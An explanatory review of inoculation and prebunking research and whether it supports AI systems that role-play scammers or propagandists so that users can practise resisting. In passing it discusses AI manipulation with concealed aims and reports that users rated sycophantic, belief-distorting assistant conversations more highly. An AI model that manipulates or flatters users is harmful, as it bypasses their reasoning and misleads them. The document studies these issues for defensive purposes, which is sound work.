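# Does research on prebunking and inoculation support AI systems that rehearse manipulation on users?

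## What are inoculation and prebunking, and what would a rehearsal by AI be?

Psychological inoculation is a way of making people harder to mislead by showing them a weakened version of a persuasive attack, along with a rebuttal, before they meet the real one. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s and took its name from medicine. A vaccine may carry a virus too weak to cause disease but strong enough to make the body build defences, and McGuire proposed that a weakened argument could do the same for a belief. Later researchers applied the method to health, politics and commerce. Since the late 2010s, many have used it against online misinformation, usually calling it prebunking. A few designers have now built AI systems that play a swindler or propagandist so that users can practise resisting.

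### Threat and refutation

McGuire began with what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone has heard them questioned. One example was the value of brushing one's teeth (Compton and van der Linden, 2026, *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*). People who have never heard a case against toothbrushing have never had to defend the habit, so they have no defence ready.

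*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* describes two main components of an inoculation message. The first is threat, a person's recognition that their position is open to attack, which motivates them to prepare. The second is refutational preemption, an answer to the attack that the person receives or works out before the real attack comes. In the toothbrushing case, a message might warn readers that they will meet articles claiming that brushing ruins the enamel, repeat the claim briefly, and then explain why ordinary brushing with a soft brush doesn't. A message that only listed the benefits of brushing would be a supportive defence, which gives arguments for the belief without mentioning any attack on it.

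Threat in this sense is different from fear, and more of it does not reliably produce more resistance. Compton and van der Linden suggest treating it as a threshold, where the message has to raise enough concern that people start defending their position. Writers usually do this with a forewarning that somebody will try to change the reader's mind, but seeing the counterarguments can be enough. An attack that is too strong for the answer that comes with it may persuade the reader instead.

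Prebunking covers inoculation and similar teaching that reaches people before a false or manipulative message does, whereas debunking corrects a falsehood afterwards. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), describes inoculation as the most common prebunking method and draws two distinctions within it.

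Inoculation can be issue-based or technique-based. Issue-based inoculation answers attacks on a single belief, such as a rumour about a vaccine. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a tactic used across many subjects, such as blaming a scapegoat or stirring up emotion in place of evidence. If the method works, someone who has learned to spot scapegoating should recognise it in stories about both migrants and bankers.

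The other distinction is how much the learner does. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a refutation that someone else has prepared. In active inoculation, they produce something themselves. McGuire had people write their own refutations, whereas players of the online game *Bad News* produce manipulative messages. This difference matters for AI systems because users who argue back at an AI playing a scammer practise resisting manipulation, while users who write the scam practise manipulating others.

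Researchers commonly test an inoculation by asking people how sure they are of a true statement before the treatment, after it, and again after a strong attack on the statement. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the 15-point certainty scale that McGuire had used. Cohen's d allows comparison between studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If inoculated people averaged 12 points after the attack, untreated people averaged 11 and the standard deviation was 2, d would be 0.5, and the average inoculated person would be surer than roughly 69 per cent of the untreated.

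### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A rehearsal of manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, because an AI that only argued well would give users practice in debate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing a person's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. Rational persuasion has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. For example, a bank clerk uses rational persuasion when showing a customer the fees on two accounts. A caller who claims that the customer's account will be empty in ten minutes is manipulating them, because the deadline is meant to stop them from checking.

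Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Many emphasise concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) ties it to an undisclosed objective to which the user has not consented. But much manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of baking, which a buyer may recognise as a tactic and still find tempting.

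Klenk also doubts that bypassing reasoning makes influence manipulative, since people accept a credible witness's word without deliberating and nobody calls that manipulation. Klenk instead asks why the influencer chose a given method. On this view, influence is manipulative if the influencer chose the method because it works and not to show the other person reasons.

The choice of definition affects whether a rehearsal counts as manipulation. If manipulation must be hidden, an AI that fully discloses its role and purpose beforehand manipulates nobody, and the user practises against an imitation. If manipulation means getting round a person's reasoning, disclosure may not prevent it, because an urgent voice and a false deadline could still hurry someone who knows that the call is an exercise. Klenk's test gives a mixed result. Taken alone, a scammer's lines are there because they work, but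 the designers may have chosen them in order to explain to the user afterwards how they work.

Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden influence, and the objection applies to any training of this kind. The objection is that such a definition encourages people to fight manipulation by teaching its victims to spot it, when regulating the manipulators may be better.

### Forms of manipulation rehearsal

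Manipulation rehearsal, in the strict sense, is practice in which an AI uses manipulative tactics on a user so that the user learns to resist them. In a reversed form, the user manipulates and software plays the audience. *Bad News* works this way with a simulated social media feed, and Szabó and colleagues describe a later game in which the player tries to win over a public of AI agents.

When the AI does the manipulating, it matters a great deal whether the user knows beforehand. In *ImmuniFraug*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a fraudster to Chinese undergraduates, who first saw a disclaimer stating that the exercise was educational and might contain distressing language. A simulated phishing email, by contrast, comes without warning and leads to a lesson only after the recipient has fallen for it. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites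 PhishGuru as an example.

Their own study of older adults falls in between. Participants heard the purpose of the project and read about the signs of fraud, but those who faced the AI scammer were simply told to chat with another person. Telling the user can thus mean anything from introducing the project in general terms to warning them exactly what is about to happen.

Designs also differ in how closely the attack fits the user's beliefs and weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues took their plots from the ten most common frauds on a police list and assigned them at random, although the AI fraudster adapted to each student's replies. Szabó and colleagues tailored the attack more closely. Their chatbot opened by appearing to doubt a true belief that the user held, and they instructed it to build the conversation around the user's reasoning.

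*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a study of warnings by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), used an AI adviser that comes even closer to a rehearsal. In the pilot interviews, the adviser had a concealed aim, and users picked the subject from a list of topics on which they had just reported low certainty. The study was designed to test the warnings, not to train users, but the same setup could be used for a rehearsal.

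| Who manipulates? | Does the user know beforehand? | Does the attack fit the user? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes | Does not apply | A *Bad News* player spreads manipulative posts on a simulated feed |
| The AI | Yes | Only through its replies | Yuan and colleagues' AI fraudster speaks after a disclaimer |
| The AI | Yes | Yes | Imagined: a user asks an AI to talk them out of a savings plan by playing on worries they have told it |
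| A program without conversational AI | No | No | A standard simulated phishing email, with the lesson after the click |
| The AI | Not of the purpose | Yes | Szabó and colleagues' chatbot works from the user's own reasoning, and the researchers explain the purpose at the end |

### A call from "your bank"

Suppose that a woman named Maria opens an app that offers practice against telephone fraud. The session might run as follows.

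1. The app informs Maria that a voice will pose as her bank, that she should invent any details she gives, and that the word "exit" ends the call. This is a forewarning, and it matches the threat in an inoculation.
2. The phone rings. A calm voice from "the fraud department" asks whether she has just spent £640 at an electronics shop. A sample of the attack belongs to inoculation too, although a conventional message sets the answer beside it.
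3. Maria replies that she would rather ring the number on the back of her card. The voice answers that the money will be gone before anyone picks up, and asks for the code on her screen. Here the session goes beyond an ordinary inoculation, since the attack responds to her own objection and grows stronger when she resists.
4. Maria reads out an invented code. An inoculation has no counterpart to this step. McGuire weakened the attack so that the belief would survive it, whereas in a rehearsal the attack can win.
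5. The AI drops the role and explains. The caller borrowed the bank's authority, invented a deadline and steered her away from ringing back, the one step that would have exposed the fraud. This is refutational preemption. It follows the practice attack but still comes before any real one.
6. The AI asks Maria to put into her own words what she will do next time, which is active inoculation in McGuire's sense.

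An AI rehearsal differs most from a conventional inoculation in what makes the dose weak. Conventionally, the argument is weak and comes with a refutation, which keeps the attack from succeeding. Maria's caller uses tactics at close to full strength, and only the setting protects her, because she knows it is practice and no money can leave her account. Yuan and colleagues designed for this realism by holding back the obvious warning signs and having the AI fraudster press harder when a student hesitated. If the rehearsal isn't announced at the start, the user doesn't know it is practice until the explanation afterward.

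McGuire also wanted to protect something different, a belief that people already held. Maria needs the skill of noticing pressure and breaking off to check, without coming to distrust every genuine call from her bank. Technique-based inoculation has already moved partway from protecting beliefs to teaching skills. Compton and van der Linden add feedback to the theory for a similar reason, since people may need to try, make mistakes and hear how they did before they can tell manipulation from honest influence. Inoculation research therefore bears fairly directly on the warning, the explanation and Maria's own answer, but much less directly on the live pressure and the experience of giving in, which need evidence of their own.

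### Must people be fooled in order to learn?

Komissarov (2026) argues in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that the experience of being fooled is what teaches people. Komissarov, a bioinformatician who runs courses on using AI, is concerned with ordinary AI assistants that flatter users or state errors with confidence, rather than with telephone swindlers. The paper starts from an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, in which the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but users rated conversations more highly when the potential for such harm was greater. If users find the distortion pleasant, they will not learn to avoid it just by using the product.

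Komissarov therefore proposes guided exposure to AI failures in a three-phase cycle. Learners start out enthusiastic and trust the output. They then encounter a failure that has consequences for them, and their frustration or embarrassment serves as the threat. Finally, they calibrate, learning which outputs to accept, which to check and which to take to a human expert.

One student on a 57-person course let an AI design the whole architecture of a program, which then failed in a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards designed the architecture alone, using the AI only to write individual functions. Another student received lavish praise from an AI for a statistical method with a basic flaw that a classmate spotted at once, and then began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking for its approval.

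These are a teacher's anecdotes. The course had no control group and didn't use a validated measure of trust before and after, and Komissarov calls the application of inoculation theory to AI "empirically untested".

Komissarov's theoretical argument is also weak where it classes merely telling students about AI's invented facts as a supportive defence. McGuire found such defences weaker than refutation, so Komissarov concludes that instruction cannot replace the experience of failure. But a supportive defence leaves out the attack altogether. A teacher who warns students that AI systems make up references has given them a forewarning, and one who also shows them how to catch a made-up reference has given them the refutation. In McGuire's terms, that lesson is already a passive inoculation, and it doesn't require humiliating anyone.

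## Does a weakened attack protect better than information or a warning?

Komissarov's case against mere instruction relies on an experiment that McGuire and a colleague, Demetrios Papageorgis, published in 1961. They chose four cultural truisms and prepared students differently for an attack on each. A student might encounter objections and their refutation for one belief, only supporting arguments for another, and nothing for a third. The students rated each belief on the 15-point scale after this preparation, and again a few days later after reading a strong attack. Their ratings fell least for the beliefs where they had encountered a refutation of the objections.

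Some students wrote out their defence and others read a prepared one. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, judge from the published averages that writing and reading worked equally well. McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics to calculate the exact size of the effect, so Fransen and colleagues conservatively estimate a Cohen's d of about 0.7 compared with supportive arguments and 0.9 compared with no preparation.

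### Old objections and new ones

McGuire gave fuller figures for a companion experiment in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961). In that experiment, 168 students at the University of Illinois each attended a two-hour session that they believed was a trial of a test of analytic thinking. They read messages of about 600 words on health and underlined the main point of each paragraph, which kept them attentive and helped to hide the attempt to persuade them.

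One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A refutational message presented two objections, that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation, and answered both in detail. The attack either developed the same two objections or introduced new ones, such as the claim that routine check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs.

| What the students read | Average belief afterwards, out of 15 |
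|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| The attack alone | 9.94 |
| Supportive arguments, then the attack | 10.54 |
| A refutation, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| A refutation, then an attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Both kinds of defence, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |
| An attack, then a refutation of the same objections | 12.31 |
| An attack, then a refutation of other objections | 9.62 |

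Refutation gave almost complete protection against the objections it had answered and none against new ones. Two earlier experiments had also found strong protection against new objections, but in those the attack came two days or a week after the defence. McGuire suspected that students whose confidence had been shaken needed time to look for their own reasons. Students who read both kinds of defence had already been given reasons, which would explain why they resisted the attack better.

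Students who read supportive arguments and faced no attack averaged 13.48, the highest score in the experiment, but the same arguments made no reliable difference when an attack followed. A lesson can therefore leave people more confident but hardly any more resistant to attack, so a user's confidence at the end of a practice session is poor evidence that the session worked.

The last two rows are the most relevant to a rehearsal, where the attack also comes before the explanation. McGuire found that a refutation repaired a belief about as well as it protected one beforehand, but only if it addressed the objections the students had just read. Refuting other objections did not repair the damage. On this evidence, an AI that has spent ten minutes frightening someone about their bank account needs to refute the specific claims it made, and a general lesson about fraud may not be enough. McGuire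 did not attack the repaired beliefs again, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who are attacked first and taught afterwards resist the next attempt.

### The replication

Nobody directly repeated the 1961 experiment for sixty years. When Fransen and colleagues did, they made three main changes. They used two truisms instead of four, assigned each person to a single condition, and ran the whole study online with only reading tasks. One truism, about the benefits of antibiotics, came from McGuire's original materials. The other was that investing in education is important. Of the 1,331 Dutch students who began, 679 remained in the analysis. Participants read essays of 700 to 800 words, or none, and two to seven days later read a strong attack of similar length.

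| Preparation | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive arguments | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Inoculation cut the fall in belief by more than a third. Its advantage, measured in Cohen's d, was about 0.4 over no preparation and 0.5 over supportive arguments. The 0.4 is roughly half the estimate for the original experiment, while the 0.5 is closer to it.

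The size of the fall makes inoculation look slightly more effective than it was, because the inoculated students started lower. Reading the objections may have weakened their belief slightly, even with the answers alongside. After the attack, they scored only 0.6 of a point higher than the students who had read nothing, which is a real but modest benefit on a 15-point scale.

Inoculation clearly beat no preparation when the subject was education, but on antibiotics the two groups' scores fell by 1.06 and 1.40 points, too close to tell apart. Fransen and colleagues suggest that sixty-year-old medical arguments may have lost their credibility, and that students may have found it hard to rate antibiotics without having read anything about them. The second explanation fits the scores, because unprepared students began much less sure about antibiotics than about education, so their scores had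 less room to fall.

The study's exclusions are a further problem. Following McGuire's focus on firmly held beliefs, Fransen and colleagues dropped 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief, but they took that score after the students had read the essays. If an inoculation essay had talked someone out of a belief, that person would have been dropped before the attack, and the averages would not show the harm. This risk is probably small for a reading exercise, but a trial of a rehearsal in which an AI presses hard should count anyone who gives up a belief during the practice attack.

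### The pooled results

The broadest check on the classic theory is a meta-analysis that John Banas and Stephen Rains published in 2010. Rains also worked on the later replication. The meta-analysis pooled 54 tests and found that inoculation protected better than both no treatment and supportive messages. Fransen and colleagues restate the effects as a Cohen's d of a little over 0.4 against no treatment and about 0.2 against supportive messages. This means the average inoculated person resists better than about 66 per cent of untreated people and about 58 per cent of people given supportive messages, where 50 per cent would mean no advantage.

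The smaller number, which compares inoculation with a supportive message, is the relevant one for rehearsal, because the realistic alternative to practising with an AI swindler is usually a leaflet or a talk rather than nothing. It rests on less evidence, since only about half of the pooled studies included a supportive message. Banas and Rains also had to leave out all of McGuire's own experiments because the necessary statistics were missing.

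Several of the theory's finer predictions did not hold up:

- **Threat.** People who felt more threatened should have resisted more. Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance as threat rose.
- **Involvement.** How much the subject mattered to people made no significant difference either.
- **Delay.** McGuire expected resistance to grow for a while, as people gathered arguments, and then to fade. In the pooled data it was about as strong immediately as after a moderate delay, and it weakened after two weeks.

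In the pooled data, inoculation worked equally well against objections that the message had refuted and objections that it had not mentioned, a prediction that McGuire's single-session experiment had supported less well. But the new objections concerned the same belief. Somebody who has heard one argument against vaccines answered may cope better with another argument against vaccines, but coping with a fraudulent phone call is a very different task.

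*Inoculating Resolve* (2022) illustrates the result on threat. It tested messages meant to protect people's New Year resolutions against the usual temptations to drop them. The messages raised threat, but readers' attitudes, confidence and intention to keep the resolution were no better protected than those of people who had read no message. Rehearsal designers therefore have little reason to expect a more alarming practice call to protect users better.

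### Warnings without an answer

People who are only warned of a persuasive appeal have to prepare their own defence. Giving a warning takes much less effort than running a rehearsal, and health campaigns that coach teenagers to "say no" to drugs rely partly on the same idea. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, pooled the experiments on such warnings. Warned people tended to resist the appeal once they had received it. While they were still waiting for it, however, their opinions often shifted towards it, apparently because conceding a little early felt better than being persuaded later.

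A warning can thus give some of the protection of an inoculation, but it doesn't teach people how to answer the attack. It may be enough for people who already know a good reply. Warning a customer that a scammer may call helps her much less if she doesn't know that a bank will not ask for the code on her screen.

Wood and Quinn also note that experimenters usually hide a coming appeal from participants, in part so that it has its full effect. Similarly, a user who knows that the next caller in a rehearsal is a simulated fraudster is on guard in a way that no real target is, and may do well in the exercise for that reason alone.

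### Seeing one's own mistake

Komissarov claimed that people learn to resist manipulation by being fooled. The closest early test is *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002), which used advertisements that borrow an expert's authority. The researchers taught students to ask whether the person pictured was an expert on the product or only looked like one. In the first of three experiments, students who learned this rule found advertisements with sham experts less persuasive and those with genuine experts more persuasive. The lesson made them more discriminating, whereas a crude warning might have made them suspicious of both kinds of advertisement.

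In the third experiment, the researchers varied how students learned that misleading advertisements could fool them. They simply told one group that people like them could be fooled. Another group first wrote down what they thought of a misleading advertisement. The researchers then had them look back at their answers and pointed out that anyone who had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing had been fooled. This second group resisted misleading advertisements most.

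The likely reason is the illusion in the paper's title. Most people believe that advertising works on others, so a general warning seems meant for somebody else, but a person's own written answer is harder to dismiss. This supports Komissarov's position and is the best evidence in the older research for letting a practice attack succeed.

This evidence supports only a mild version of the idea. Both groups had learned the rule, so the mistake added to the teaching rather than replacing it. The mistake was also small and private. A student had thought well of a printed advertisement for a minute or two, with no money at stake and nobody watching, unlike the public failure that Komissarov's student called humiliating. If seeing one's own mistake is what helps, users who see through the AI at once during a rehearsal miss that part of the lesson, and an easy win could even strengthen the illusion.

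### Advising somebody else

People may be able to learn to resist scams without facing a weakened attack. In a field experiment sponsored by AARP, an American organisation for older people, participants advised others not to fall for fraudulent telemarketing. According to Deng and colleagues, who later designed an AI exercise around the same idea, giving this advice significantly reduced the participants' own susceptibility to scams.

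The method resembles active inoculation, because people trying to talk someone out of a bad decision have to find the arguments themselves. It also avoids telling older people that they are easy to fool, since they take the role of the person who knows better. AARP did not compare advising with being fooled, so the experiment cannot show which works better. But it weakens the claim that instruction has to be unpleasant to work. Of the studies described here, it also comes closest to the frauds that rehearsal designers have in mind.

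### Written attacks and live ones

All the attacks in the 1961 companion experiment were authoritative-sounding texts full of supposed facts, which the students had to read. McGuire thought it risky to assume the same results for attacks from friends or from an authority figure in the room. A phone scammer who claims to be from the fraud department is much more like that authority figure than like a 600-word essay.

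The beliefs were also unusual. McGuire expected refutation to have less of an advantage over supportive arguments when people already knew that a belief was controversial, because they would then have a reason to take the supportive arguments seriously. Beliefs that people rarely hear challenged may also be getting rarer. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original truisms on 56 students, none of the beliefs reached an average score of 13, the minimum they had set for a truism.

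Technique-based lessons also have a limitation, because a person may know that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it, as Fransen and colleagues point out. In the imagined call from her bank, Maria could notice the pressure and still read out her code.

Most importantly, the attack in these experiments never changed in response to the reader. Someone who thinks of a good reply to an essay against yearly check-ups doesn't have to defend that reply, but Maria's caller may rebut an equally good one in the next sentence.

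## Do prebunking games and videos sharpen judgement or only raise suspicion?

Online games come closer to a live exchange than McGuire's essays did, because the player makes choices and the game reacts to them. The best known is *Bad News*, which people have played more than a million times. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe it in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The player runs a fake news operation and chooses which stories to post, while meters show followers and credibility. If credibility drops to zero, the player loses. Winning requires six techniques, each earning a badge: impersonating people, using emotional language, driving groups apart, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A game takes about 15 minutes. *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game, covers three techniques and deals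 only with COVID-19.

The games have players act as propagandists because the designers hoped that people who had used a trick would recognise it when somebody tried it on them.

Watching a video takes much less effort than playing a game. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos, each about a minute and a half long and devoted to one technique. They covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of their argument. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique and gives a few harmless examples, such as a joke from the cartoon *Family Guy* in the video on incoherence. The researchers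 kept politics out so that viewers wouldn't feel the videos were attacking their side.

### The first results

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*, published the first large test of the game in 2019. About 14,000 players took a voluntary survey inside the game, rating the reliability of the same five news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. The researchers wrote three false items to illustrate techniques from the game and took two true ones from the news. Ratings of the false items fell by a Cohen's d of at least 0.30 and those of the true items hardly changed (0.04 at most), but the study had no control group.

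Basol and colleagues added a control group in 2020. They randomly assigned 198 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris*, and had everyone rate 18 false and three true posts before and after playing. Ratings of the false posts fell further among the *Bad News* players, and the researchers concluded that the game worked as a "broad-spectrum" inoculation. They did not report how people rated the three true posts.

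The video experiments had a stronger design. In six laboratory studies with about 6,500 people, Roozenbeek and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to watch an inoculation video or a neutral one. Participants then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions of similar content and length, only one of which used the technique from the video, and participants saw one version at random. Someone who had only become more suspicious would tend to mark down both versions, so the researchers measured the difference between the ratings of the two. The table gives each video's effect on that difference, in Cohen's d.

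| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When the researchers repeated the emotional-language experiment a year later, all three effects were larger, at 0.67, 0.44 and 0.34.

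The five videos taught people to recognise manipulation techniques, but did much less to improve the judgements that this was supposed to help. The average effect was 0.50 for recognising the technique, 0.21 for judging whether a post is trustworthy and 0.17 for deciding whether to share it. The effect on recognition was far smaller when the same team showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube.

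### Two ways to catch more falsehoods

A person can identify more false messages by getting better at telling them from true ones, or by calling more messages false, including true ones. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Researchers in this field call the first an improvement in discernment, or discrimination, and the second a change in response bias.

Suppose that people initially call 70 per cent of false items false, and also call 30 per cent of true items false. The usual measure of discernment is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is a different quantity from Cohen's d:

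d′ = z(share of false items called false) − z(share of true items called false)

z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For 70 per cent, z is 0.52, and for 30 per cent it is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.05. Someone who guessed would call the same share of each kind false and score zero.

| | False items called false | True items called false | Gap | d′ |
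|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 85% | 49.5% | 35.5 points | 1.05 |
| After training that improves discernment | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 1.37 |

The training that added suspicion made people no better at telling true items from false ones. They caught 85 per cent of the false items, up from 70, but they also came to reject almost half of the true ones. A researcher who looked only at the false items would still prefer this training.

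The gap between the two rates is a better measure, but it can mislead too. Someone who trusts almost everything might call 30 per cent of false items and 6 per cent of true items false, a gap of 24 points. If that person simply grows more suspicious and the rates rise to 70 and 30 per cent, the gap widens to 40 points while d′ barely changes. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, therefore object to the usual practice of subtracting ratings of false news from ratings of true news. Their objection also applies to the scores in the video experiments, although the matched posts make those scores more informative than most.

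Added suspicion does more harm when manipulation is rare. Suppose a person receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are manipulative. At the original rates, they catch 35 of the 50 and wrongly reject 285 of the 950 honest ones. After training that only adds suspicion, they catch 42 or 43 and wrongly reject about 470. For each extra manipulative message they catch, they wrongly reject about 25 more honest ones.

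Whether that trade-off is bad depends on what people do when they reject a message. If Maria, the imagined app user, responds to every suspicious call by ringing the number on her bank card, 25 unnecessary calls may be worth making to protect her savings. But if the same suspicion leads her to ignore genuine fraud alerts, she could lose the money. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham similarly argue that refusing to believe good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may do more harm than believing that phone masts cause the disease.

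People also seem to lean towards suspicion before any training. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, pooled 67 papers covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, usually by a wide margin. But in 203 of them, they made more errors on true news than on false news. At least for news, a lesson that only adds suspicion would worsen the type of error people already make more often.

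### The 2023 reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the raw data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, including the two described above, to separate discernment from response bias. Participants had rated items on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could count a rating as "believed" at 2 or above, then at 3 or above, and so on. Each cut-off gives one pair of rates, and the pairs trace a curve. The area under the curve measures discernment, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score, without relying on the bell-curve assumption behind d′.

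Discernment rose by a Cohen's d of 0.17 among people who had played one of the prebunking games and by 0.09 among those who had played *Tetris* or nothing, a difference of 0.08 that could easily be due to chance. The tendency to call items false rose by 0.57 after the prebunking games and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference of 0.41. On this reading, the games mostly made people more sceptical of all items, whether true or false.

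In the data from Basol and colleagues, for example, *Bad News* players also found three true posts less credible after the game, but these posts were missing from the original paper. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, the gain in discernment was 0.09 and not significant, and the shift towards disbelief was 0.47.

Discernment did improve in the 2019 survey, by 0.17. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of items. One true headline was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. Players rated the true items 6.10 out of 7 on average before playing, and a 15-minute game was very unlikely to make them doubt something they had heard on the news for years. The false items were more obscure, such as a claim that a salary dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*. When Basol and colleagues used true items that were just as obscure,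 including one about television ratings for the Super Bowl, the improvement disappeared.

Differences between test items can even produce an apparent effect in people who had no training. In one *Go Viral!* experiment, people who had played *Tetris* instead were better at telling true from false a week later, probably because the later test used easier items.

For the reanalysis, the two researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they had only eight sets of results from people who played the games. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 for the difference in discernment, so the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 0.4. The reanalysis shows that the early papers had not established that the games improve discernment, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in its title.

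A shift in response bias also isn't always harmful. In the worked example, people whose discernment improved called more items false overall because they caught more of the false ones. Measures of bias count this as a shift towards disbelief, even though people trust true items as much as before. The 2019 data fit this pattern, with a bias shift of 0.40 and almost no change for the true items. The shift is a problem if people stop believing true messages, as they did in the Basol data.

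### Practice on true items

In response to this criticism, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including the games' designers Roozenbeek and van der Linden, tested whether marking people's answers after the game would help (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*).

In their first experiment, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated 12 posts, three of them true. After each answer, half were told whether the post was true, whether they had judged it correctly and which technique it used. A week later, this group rated false posts as less reliable than the other players did (by 0.56 standard deviations, adjusting for each group's starting ratings) and true posts as more reliable (by 1.03). Players without feedback had become slightly more sceptical of false posts, but their ratings of true ones had not changed.

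A second experiment, with just over 300 people, compared kinds of feedback. Telling people whether they were right lowered their ratings of false posts and raised their ratings of true ones. Asking them to name the technique as well raised their ratings of true posts but did not reliably lower their ratings of false ones. This is a small problem for technique-based inoculation, because naming the technique added no measurable benefit over just telling people whether they were right.

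The team then added a feedback exercise to the live versions of *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, a similar game in which the player secretly stirs up trouble in a peaceful community during an election campaign. Players judged a few headlines, and those who called a real one misleading in *Harmony Square* saw a warning that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". Without this exercise, both games lowered belief in true news as well as false news. Adding it improved discernment, mainly because players became better at recognising true news. The researchers couldn't assign players at random, so they compared people who had played in different weeks.

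The size of the improvement is disputed. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report gains in discernment of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 for the three live *Bad News* experiments with feedback, and consider gains of this kind negligible. These figures come from a signal detection analysis of tests taken immediately after play, whereas the much larger effects in the first two experiments come from average ratings a week later. Feedback seems to remove some of the undue suspicion, but its effect on discernment is uncertain and possibly small.

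The critics have tested their own intervention, which also relies on feedback. In *An inductive learning intervention to improve news veracity discernment* (2026), people practised sorting true and false headlines and found out immediately whether they were right. Discernment improved in the first experiment, with 214 people, though the statistical evidence was weak. The effect was smaller in the second experiment, which added badges and other game elements.

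Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why *Bad News* might fail without feedback. The game gives players a lot of practice with false news and almost none with true news, but they need to know both to tell them apart. The signs it teaches can also appear in true news, such as when a reputable newspaper covers a subject in a polarising way.

An AI rehearsal could easily repeat both faults. If every call in Maria's practice app is a fraud, she can get a perfect score by hanging up on everyone, and the app will have trained her to do that. Real banks also ring unexpectedly about suspicious payments, so urgency alone doesn't identify a fraudster. The advertising lessons that Sagarin and colleagues tested avoided this problem because they taught students to tell sham experts from genuine ones. A telephone rehearsal could do the same by mixing in honest calls and counting it as a mistake when the user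 refuses one.

### Pooled results that disagree

Several teams have pooled the experiments, and their conclusions conflict partly because they pooled different things.

In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), Lu, Hu and colleagues combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concluded that inoculation improves discernment. But only 12 of the studies reported discernment in judging credibility, and 35 of the 42 mostly tested people straight after the lesson. Seabrooke and colleagues looked at the studies that both Lu's team and the 2023 reanalysis covered, and for those, Lu's team had also found that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news. The two analyses therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement may come from the other kinds of inoculation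 that Lu's team included.

A larger preprint, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, pools 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants. Inoculation lowered the credibility of misleading content by a Cohen's d of 0.35 and people's stated willingness to share it by 0.23. These are solid short-term effects, but both concern only misleading content. Greater suspicion would produce the same results, so they can't show whether inoculation sharpens judgement.

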